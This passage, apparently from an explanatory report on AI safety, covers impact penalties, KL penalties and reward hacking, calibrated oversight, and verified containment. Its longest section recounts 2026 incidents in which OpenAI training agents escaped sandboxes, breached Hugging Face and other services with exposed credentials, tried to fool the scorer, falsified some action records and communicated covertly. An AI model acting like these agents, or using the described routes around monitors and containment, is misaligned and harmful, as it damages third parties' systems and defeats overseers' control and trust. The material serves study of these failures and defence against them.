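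The test is less safe if the measure normally registers explosions but a clever agent can fool it. The button makes the bait itself harmless, but the agent must interfere with the measure to collect its reward, and it might do so in a dangerous way, such as by taking over the computer that calculates i. A large bait helps because it encourages the agent to press the button while its deception is still likely to fail. The explosion exposes the attempt whether or not the deception works.

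A good measure might also fail to prevent the explosion. AUP can fail to register distant effects, so it might not penalize an explosion in an empty desert but still discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. It would then fail the button test despite protecting against a more serious danger. A measure that reliably registers explosions might still miss a changed number in a results file. A developer would have to think of each kind of harm in advance and create a separate bait for it.

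The button is therefore more useful for showing that an impact measure is bad than for showing that it is good. If the agent doesn't press it, the developer learns only that this agent did not find a way to cheat in that test. A more capable agent might, so the developer would have to repeat the test as the agent improves.

Google DeepMind's *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* uses bait to test a model's tendencies, whereas Cohen wanted to test the safeguard. Its coding evaluations test whether a model given the opportunity will pursue instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which help with many other goals. A model may behave well in such an evaluation only because it recognises the test. Cohen's agent would have less reason to hold back, because recognising the test would not change the reward on offer. This assumes that the agent really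 is myopic and that taking the bait really is rewarded.

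## Limits in language-model training: distance from a trusted model and calibrated penalties

Developers of language models already use a penalty similar to an impact penalty. When they train a model with RL, they often subtract from its reward a measure of how far its behaviour has moved from an earlier model's. They know the earlier model fairly well, so a new model that stays close to it should not do anything very surprising.

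### The KL penalty

In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred ones higher. The language model then trains to earn high scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and r is the reward model's score. The model in training is π, and the reference model, π_ref, is often the version from just before RL. The weight β (beta) does the job that λ does in AUP. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

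KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

A developer can estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the model in training and dividing each response's probability under that model by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model more often produces responses that the reference model rarely produces.

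The textbook explains that without the KL penalty, a model may exploit errors in the reward model. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as the most common protection against reward hacking. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) adds that the penalty helps keep training stable and the text fluent.

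One advantage of the KL penalty for an untrusted model is that β can have its full value from the first update, because RL usually starts from the reference model and the divergence therefore starts at zero. By contrast, AUP in SafeLife needed over a million steps of preparation before any penalty applied. Like any penalty in the reward, though, the KL penalty cannot block a harmful action.

### Unusual behaviour and harmful effects

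A KL penalty limits how much a model's behaviour changes, regardless of how that change affects the world. Suppose a model can run commands on a server, and the reference model would delete the server's database once in a million attempts. A new model that always deletes it has a KL divergence from the reference model of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.38 units of reward. The penalty would be the same if the one-in-a-million action were harmless, such as printing a poem.

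Training can also make the deletion much more common without making it certain. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises the penalised reward:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

If deleting the database earns 1 unit more reward than every alternative, the exponential multiplies its odds by about 22,000, and the best policy deletes the database in about 2% of attempts. If it earns 2 units more, the best policy deletes it in 99.8% of attempts. The penalty is even smaller for harm that the reference model already causes. If the reference model takes an action half the time, a policy that always takes it incurs a divergence of 0.69 nats, which reduces its reward by 0.07 units.

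The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that limiting policy changes makes models less prone to bizarre solutions, but notes that people want small changes in outcomes rather than in actions. One reader suggested in reply that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, so it discourages gibberish but could still let a model write long, natural paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking.

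*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares how often two policies visit each state, instead of how they choose actions, which ties the penalty more closely to outcomes. This gave better results on the true objective in all the environments tested. However, the penalty still measures difference from a reference policy, so it reflects how unusual a state is, not how bad it is.

### An imitation of trusted people

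Michael Cohen, who proposed the bait test, later examined whether a KL limit would restrain a highly capable agent. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that the reference model is a prediction of what trusted people would do rather than a trusted person.

Suppose people never take some action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1%. The model is still a good imitation, since the people's KL divergence from it is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the reference model, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it does something they never do.

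A careful imitator has to make errors of this kind, because in an unfamiliar situation it has too little information to rule out everything that people would refuse to do. It therefore leaves those actions some probability, and RL can then find and amplify them. Simple behaviours are the easiest to amplify, because the imitator assigns simple explanations a higher probability and is slow to exclude them. Cohen and colleagues argue that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in this sense, since a short program can describe them.

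They prove a version of this for an idealised imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Let E be an event that has never happened. Every hypothesis then has a variant that predicts the same behaviour until E and near-perfect pursuit of reward afterwards. The variant's program is longer by at most

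Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

bits. K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and U is the utility function that the agent maximises. The agent aims to exceed an expected utility of v, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. Since E has never happened, no data can count against the variant, so it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original hypothesis's weight. After E, the agent can switch to near-perfect pursuit of reward, and the total KL cost for the rest of its life is at most a fixed multiple of Δ.

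With an unrealistically short Δ of 20 bits, the variant would have about a millionth of the original weight, and the switch would add at most about 13.9 nats. Real programs would be longer, but the bound does not rise with the harm done or with the time the agent has left to act.

More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that is still unprecedented takes a longer program to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A new test environment also creates many situations that the model's training data did not contain.

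The theorem shows that such a policy exists but does not show that training would find it, and no real system can carry out the idealised inference. Cohen and colleagues do not recommend a different measure of distance either. They show that under a limit on total variation distance, another common measure, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even with a perfect imitation of people.

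### The silent teacher

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text. In a simulated chat, an RL agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote a student's. A separate sentiment model rated each student reply from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

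An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never got started. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agent learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and the sentiment model rated an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few silences. Mixtral then assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that change, and the agent stayed silent less reliably.

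A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that would otherwise happen once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. The agent was therefore probably much further from real people than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5-turbo, as the judge, rated the original Mixtral above the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 88.7%.

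Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower average divergence per token, but the silences were no less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more frequent. Developers who monitor only the average per token could miss a complete change in the behaviour of an agent that works for thousands of steps.

Silence is a mild failure. The experiment also leaves one step of the theory untested, because the silent policy was simple for some reason other than earning nearly maximal reward.

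### A reference model that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues proposed a more cautious imitator. It keeps every hypothesis that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the action gets 0. The probabilities of all actions may add up to less than 1, and the imitator requests help from a person with the remaining probability. As long as the correct hypothesis is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. A policy that stays within a KL budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within that budget relative to the people.

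Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator in practice. In theory, its requests for help become rare over time, but it would probably ask most often at the start, when a developer most needs the protection.

In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. People can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if it involves steps they would never have taken. Another reader doubted that imitation is fundamentally more limited than reward, since people cannot always extend past rewards to new situations either. Cohen and colleagues accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman ability. That would matter less to a developer who needs the constraint only during testing.

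### How well the KL penalty works in practice

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the outcome of training with a KL penalty depends on how often the reward contains enormous errors. If such errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty lets the best policy achieve arbitrarily high real utility. If they are more common, a policy can earn unlimited reward and be no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues measured several reward models in which the errors appeared to be rare enough, but warned that this might not be true of future sources of reward.

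Experimental results differ on how much the penalty helps. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that, with an ordinary reward model, a policy did much better when trained with a KL penalty than without one. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a flawed judge with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and found similar reward hacking at every weight. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, but according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it penalises all deviations alike, which also reduces useful exploration.

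Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models used a KL penalty. Several open projects have since dropped it for models that learn to reason at length. *DAPO* (2025) omits it because such training can move the model far from its starting point anyway. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three other projects that got strong results without the penalty, and two that kept it and also improved. Another project, Skywork-OR1, dropped the penalty after finding that it pulled the model back toward the reference model until progress on a mathematics test stalled. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to remove the penalty when they want training to change the model most.

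### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

A KL penalty does not measure harm, so it can penalize writing a limerick as much as deleting a database. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, uses scores that can reflect harm. Its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), adapts AUP, which needs an estimate of how much reward the agent could still earn on each auxiliary goal. Because such estimates are hard to obtain for a language model, CCO instead accepts any numerical score of a proposed action, including one from a smaller language model.

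At each step s, the main agent has several candidate actions. One is a cautious default, a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. CCO picks the action a with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ_t · Δ(s, a), where Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

U is the main agent's score for the action, and q_i is the score from overseer i. The overseers do not have to agree on what is good. An action is penalised if their scores for it are higher or lower than their scores for the default.

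After each action, CCO changes the penalty's weight:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

The loss ℓ_t is 1 for a violation, 0 for a safe action, and somewhere in between for partial harm. The developer chooses the target violation rate α (alpha) and the step size η (eta). With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. One violation therefore raises λ as much as 19 safe actions lower it, so λ stays level over time if one action in 20 is a violation.

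### The guarantee

Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

λ₀ is the starting weight, and λ̄ is the weight at which the agent always chooses the default. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. It assumes that the default never causes a loss, that the overseers' scores separate every other candidate from the default, and that the numbers of possible states and actions are finite. CCO must also observe each loss exactly and immediately, and λ₀ must not exceed λ̄ + η.

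The second term shrinks over time but can be large at first. Suppose λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0, and α and η are as before. The bound then allows 11 violations on top of the 5%. Over 300 actions, that is 26 violations, or 8.7%. Over the first 11 actions, the bound allows every action to be a violation.

The developer does not need to know λ̄ in advance, but its value depends on the overseers. If no harmful action gains more than B over the default, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ (kappa), a weight of B/κ prevents all harmful actions. With B = 1 and κ = 0.5, the safe weight is 2. If the overseers barely notice some harmful action and κ is 0.01, the safe weight could be as high as 100. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.3, CCO might then need more than 300 violations to reach it.

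### Tests on code and text games

The main experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, using up to 12, 8 and 4 turns. In about half of the cases, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the 12-turn patch. The other two patches were always honest, and the 4-turn patch was the default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. U depended only on the number of turns.

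The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the solve rate expected from choosing at random between the default and the patch with the most work, at the same rate of flawed patches.

| Method | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved | Solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, α = 0.01 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| CCO, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
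| CCO, α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CCO, α = 0.15 | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| CCO, α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| CCO, α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

CCO kept close to every target. But this does not show that the overseers could recognise flawed patches, because the weight adjusts until the rate matches the target even if they recognise them poorly. Skilled overseers should help CCO solve more problems than the random mix, but it solved only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points more, or one to four problems out of 300. The results were more encouraging in a simpler version of the experiment, where five overseers with specialised instructions held flawed patches to 6.3% while CCO deferred on 66% of problems. Deferring on the same share at random would have let through about 10%.

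CCO also hit its targets with other models. With GPT-5.4 as the agent and a target of 5%, ten GPT-5.4-mini overseers gave a rate of 4.7% and a single overseer gave 7.1%. CCO also adapted quickly when the chance of a hidden flaw rose from 20% to 80% partway through a run with the same target. Its rate during the dangerous phase was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

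In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games with moral choices, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played while five Haiku 4.5 overseers scored the options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. With a 10% target, violations in one game fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward from 54.0 to 49.0. In a second game, violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the reward from 435 to 332. Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations and picked the least harmful option, which served as the default, so the results depend on its moral judgement as well as its play.

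One experiment compared CCO with AUP at a fixed weight. The agent crossed a gridworld where animals were common in summer and scarce in winter. At nearly equal violation rates, the CCO agent earned a reward of 70 and the AUP agent earned 62. In a sample winter run, however, the CCO agent caused 55 units of harm and the AUP agent caused 19, because CCO had relaxed the weight to allow more exploration. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, but a developer who mainly wants a safe test might prefer the slower AUP agent.

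### When one violation is too many

A guaranteed violation rate is useful when violations are frequent and repairable, such as bad patches inside a closed test environment. It offers little protection if a single violation could be catastrophic, because α is a target that CCO approaches as well as a limit. Each safe action lowers the weight, so the agent takes greater risks over a long safe period until a violation occurs.

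The paper's proof that the initial term cannot be much improved uses a case with two actions. If the harmful action scores 3 units more than the default and has a penalty of 1, the agent takes it whenever the weight λ is below 3. With α = 0.05, η = 0.3 and a starting weight of 0, the agent takes the harmful action 11 times in a row. With a starting weight of 3, it chooses the default once, which lowers λ to 2.985, and then takes the harmful action on its second step and once every 20 steps after that. If the harmful action were releasing a dangerous program, the test would be a disaster even though the guarantee held.

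Setting α to 0 stops the weight from falling. If the weight starts at λ̄ or above, the agent takes only the default action, and the developer learns nothing about the other actions. If it starts lower, any increase may come from harmful actions.

Delayed harm weakens the guarantee. If losses arrive up to D steps after the action, the bound allows up to D more violations. If nobody detects the harm, the action counts as safe and lowers the weight. Overman and Bayati write that CCO is "not as well-suited for extremely rare catastrophic events" and should accompany monitoring of individual actions.

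The paper presents CCO as a method for deployment, and its experiments also tested it only on finished language models, without changing their weights. In principle, a developer could use CCO to choose among a model's actions during training. This would avoid Hubinger's objection that a model may not learn the penalty, because the penalty would apply to a choice made outside the model. This approach is close to Barnett's idea of a readable search routine, with a language model supplying the plans.

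But the developer would need a default action that is safe regardless of the model's goals. In the SWE-bench experiment, the researchers guaranteed this by leaving two of the three patches without planted flaws, but a model with a harmful goal of its own could put a flaw in all three. CCO also applied only to the completed patches, so it did not limit what the agent did while writing them, when the agent could read files and run the project's tests.

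## OpenAI's 2026 containment failures and its move to offline training

Containment covers the steps that CCO leaves unchecked, and it avoids Hubinger's objection because it does not depend on the agent's goals. But it has to withstand the agent, and OpenAI's containment failed during training runs in May 2026 and a cybersecurity test in July. It failed again during a training run in September, even though the company had rebuilt much of it by then.

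### The limits OpenAI intended

In a technical report on the July incident, OpenAI described the environment it used for both training and testing. Each run took place in its own container, a type of sandbox with tools such as a command line and a browser. Separate controls governed the container's network connections. Some tasks allowed limited browsing, and others no internet access.

But agents often needed to install software. OpenAI did not want them to download it from public sites, so it ran an internal package service that fetched software from the internet for them. Many runs shared this service and one set of login details for it. Even a container without internet access could therefore contact a machine that had it. OpenAI also meant most agents to work separately, as it explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

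The July test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its public products. It already monitored the chains of thought of many models (the text they write as they work through a problem), but not in these tests. General security monitoring of the network continued, but otherwise only the sandbox and the models' own restraint protected other people's systems from the agents.

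### Warnings in May and June

On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent attacked the package service to try to reach the internet. It failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file wrote a note into the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. OpenAI had given the agents the login details, so they did not have to break in.

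By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package service, partly by using information on the message board. Around then, an internal team noticed the board and some of the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the later security response did not know how significant the board was.

In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the test and to the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy use brought the service down. Responders then found the break-in, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they knew about. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board.

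OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. The repair had removed one flaw, but the agents could still contact a service with an internet connection, and that service had other flaws.

Nolan (2026) reported another early sign in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board. OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks.

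### The July breach

Two models took part in the July incident. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, did most of the damage. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than the public version.

On 8 July, agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt service. On 10 July, one of them found 14 sets of user credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The credentials were exposed in a public dataset, and the agent shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents combined the credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production server processes, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded private data and four private code repositories. They went from a single process to administrator-level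 access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and stored material in someone's account at another company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that four services besides Hugging Face were hacked. OpenAI's technical report, published eight days later, described attacks on Hugging Face and one other service. The difference may depend on whether logging in with exposed credentials counts as hacking. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its products or its own customers' data.

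Hugging Face noticed the breach first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, a security alert drew attention to a separate attack, in which agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored outside the company, and by 20 July the two companies had matched their evidence. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight weeks after its staff first noticed forbidden internet access.

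### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The experiments launched tens of thousands of agents in all, so most never used this board.

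The agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer or falsify the records it might read. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that its main purpose seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

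OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check that the agents expected. The agents could have passed by submitting the flag they already had, so the attack could not improve their scores.

This mistake would also have mattered for the choice of λ, the weight of an impact penalty. A penalty has to outweigh the gain an agent expects from a harmful action, and these agents expected to turn a failure into a pass. A tester who calculated the gain from the real scoring rules would have gotten zero, and might have concluded that even a tiny λ would prevent the attack.

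The models' own restraint had some effect but was unreliable. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as if it had permission. Other agents read the board, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

METR's findings have limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's own report. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified some of the record of their actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors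 see.

### How the leaks affected training

OpenAI also searched the research model's training records for earlier examples of such behaviour. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common over one training run, and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. It found a weakness in the test setup, obtained the original program, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

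Some of the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that had trained while the first board and the first route to the internet were available. Agents can therefore cause damage through a leak during training, and training can also teach the model to look for similar leaks later. An impact penalty that misses a harmful action has the same problem, because the model can still earn reward by taking that action.

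### The August pause

OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. By 25 July, it had also stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The reasons were the incident and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which OpenAI requires its strictest security.

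The company removed the package service from the environment where agents ran. It required stronger isolation for any task that executes code written by a model. It also designed the new network controls so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert is in the most serious category, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work.

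OpenAI estimated that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the attack, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if people act on it. The people who received the 27 June alert understood that agents were using a message board, but they let the run continue. The new rule corrects this by making a pause the default when staff are unsure.

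In another test after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. If that reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. Even a few could still be enough to break containment, since one agent that finds a way out can share it with others.

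### The escape of 20 September

The new controls failed within about a month. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, described an agent in training that was working on an information-search task on 20 September. OpenAI had not given it internet access, but a configuration error in a network service let it send queries to a public chatbot. This failure was much smaller than July's. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, OpenAI noticed the problem the same day. CNA, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, gave the date as 2 September, but OpenAI's statement gives 20 September.

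OpenAI paused training again and stopped running its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming the repair and testing the system further.

OpenAI was already using at least part of its offline training arrangement when an agent escaped from it in September, although the press presented offline training in October as a new policy. In its statement of 23 October, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes in full, OpenAI said that it had been removing live internet access and building an "offline world" over several months, and that the September agent had found a way outside it.

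By then, Kahn reported, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents in addition to Hugging Face. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said all of these happened on or before 20 July, but Transluce, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

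### Training in an offline world

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October. Its agents still have browsers, coding tools and applications, but they work with stored copies of web pages instead of live sites. They can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI layers containers, virtual machines, network controls and monitoring so that an agent that gets past one should meet another. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that separates the agent's programs from the physical machine running them.

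Before the restart, OpenAI told teams of agents, powered by its most cyber-capable models, to find weaknesses in this environment. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. This result doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use or that would set off an alert.

The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to break out of the virtual machines, and a way for isolated agents to exchange information through shared hardware. OpenAI fixed flaws in the software and added checks to detect the hidden communication. One flaw was in a compression tool that many other companies use, so the exercise had some benefit outside OpenAI.

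In a separate pilot review they published on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

As with Cohen's bait, an unsuccessful search shows only that these agents found nothing in the time they had. A model may become more capable during the training run that the environment has to contain. The search also requires OpenAI to run its most capable hacking agents in an environment before it knows how secure that environment is.

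OpenAI has reserved computing power to keep these searches going, and it has made them part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Developers have usually made safety cases for finished systems. For a training run, the developer has to make the argument before the model is finished, so it has to be based mainly on the environment and an estimate of how capable the model will become, rather than on tests of the finished model. If the model becomes more capable than expected, the argument may stop being valid during the run.

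Anthropic also began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

### What the new limits cost

Working offline makes training and testing less realistic. OpenAI maintains that live internet access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluations do need it. Agents can learn to search and read from stored web pages, but those pages cannot take an order or respond to an agent's actions unless someone builds a simulation of the live site. This matters because OpenAI is training many of these models to browse the web and use applications on people's behalf. Outside evaluators have not always accepted the same restriction. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute gave the company's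 models open internet access in some of its cyber tests.

Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI put the amount at roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored models, with large differences between tasks. The searches for weaknesses take additional computing power.

The limits also delay research. The first pause lasted two weeks, and the second at most eleven days. Moving each kind of research to the new environments took longer, and in August OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work first, which reduced the risk of delaying the research meant to make the precautions less necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that completely cutting AI data centres off from outside networks would add heavy overhead, according to The Vanguard USA.

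Turner worried that competition would tempt developers to skimp on impact penalties, and these drawbacks create the same temptation. Engadget reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that the company did not specify the improvements needed. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether any future relaxation is due to better safeguards or commercial pressure.

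### Proving that one layer holds

Searching for weaknesses can never show that none remain. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proposed a mathematical proof for the agentic framework, the software layer of the container that receives a model's chosen action and carries it out.

The framework accepts only certain kinds of action, such as reading a file or contacting an address. Moon and Varshney treat the model as a procedure that can return any of these actions at any step. They make no assumptions about its goals, training or intelligence, so their proofs apply even to a hostile model.

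At each step, the framework is in a state s, receives an action a, produces an outside effect e, and moves to a new state s′. A policy, written

Π(s, a, e, s′)

is true if the step is allowed and false if it is not. The proof has two parts. The first uses a simplified model of the framework and shows that Π holds at every step, for every possible sequence of actions. The second shows that the real framework starts in a state that matches the simplified model, and that each of its steps matches a step there in a way that preserves safety. It follows by induction that every step of the real framework satisfies its policy.

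Suppose the policy allows an agent to contact only one address, P. If the agent asks to contact P, the framework makes the connection. If it asks to contact any other address, the framework does nothing. These two cases cover every possible request, although no tester could try every address. A more intelligent agent gains no advantage, because any plan it devises still consists of requests covered by these two cases.

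Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, to write such a proof for PocketFlow, a very small framework. They believe it is the first such proof for an agentic framework.

The proof applies to the real world only if every outside effect passes through the framework's list of actions, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. They do not prove anything about the operating system, the sandbox, the hardware or the Python software that runs the framework. They also have to trust Dafny, the policy and the short piece of code that passes on the model's actions. If the policy permits something dangerous, the proof is still valid, but it proves the wrong property. The method does not address whether the model is truthful.

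OpenAI's failures show how much these exclusions matter. In the example, let P be an internal package service with its own internet connection. The agent contacts P, as the policy allows, and then exploits a flaw in P to reach other sites. The agent gets out even though every request satisfies the policy. To prevent this, the proof would have to cover P as well. Other weaknesses were in layers below the framework. On 19 July, agents exploited a flaw in an operating system, and in the tests before the October restart they communicated through hardware.

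Moon and Varshney accept that such layers need other protection, and recommend combining their method with a sandbox. But they note that developers test and audit sandboxes rather than prove them correct, and mention a flaw in Linux that had gone undetected for nearly ten years. A proof could still strengthen a safety case, since it would narrow the search for weaknesses to the layers it doesn't cover.

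### The case for hard limits in the environment

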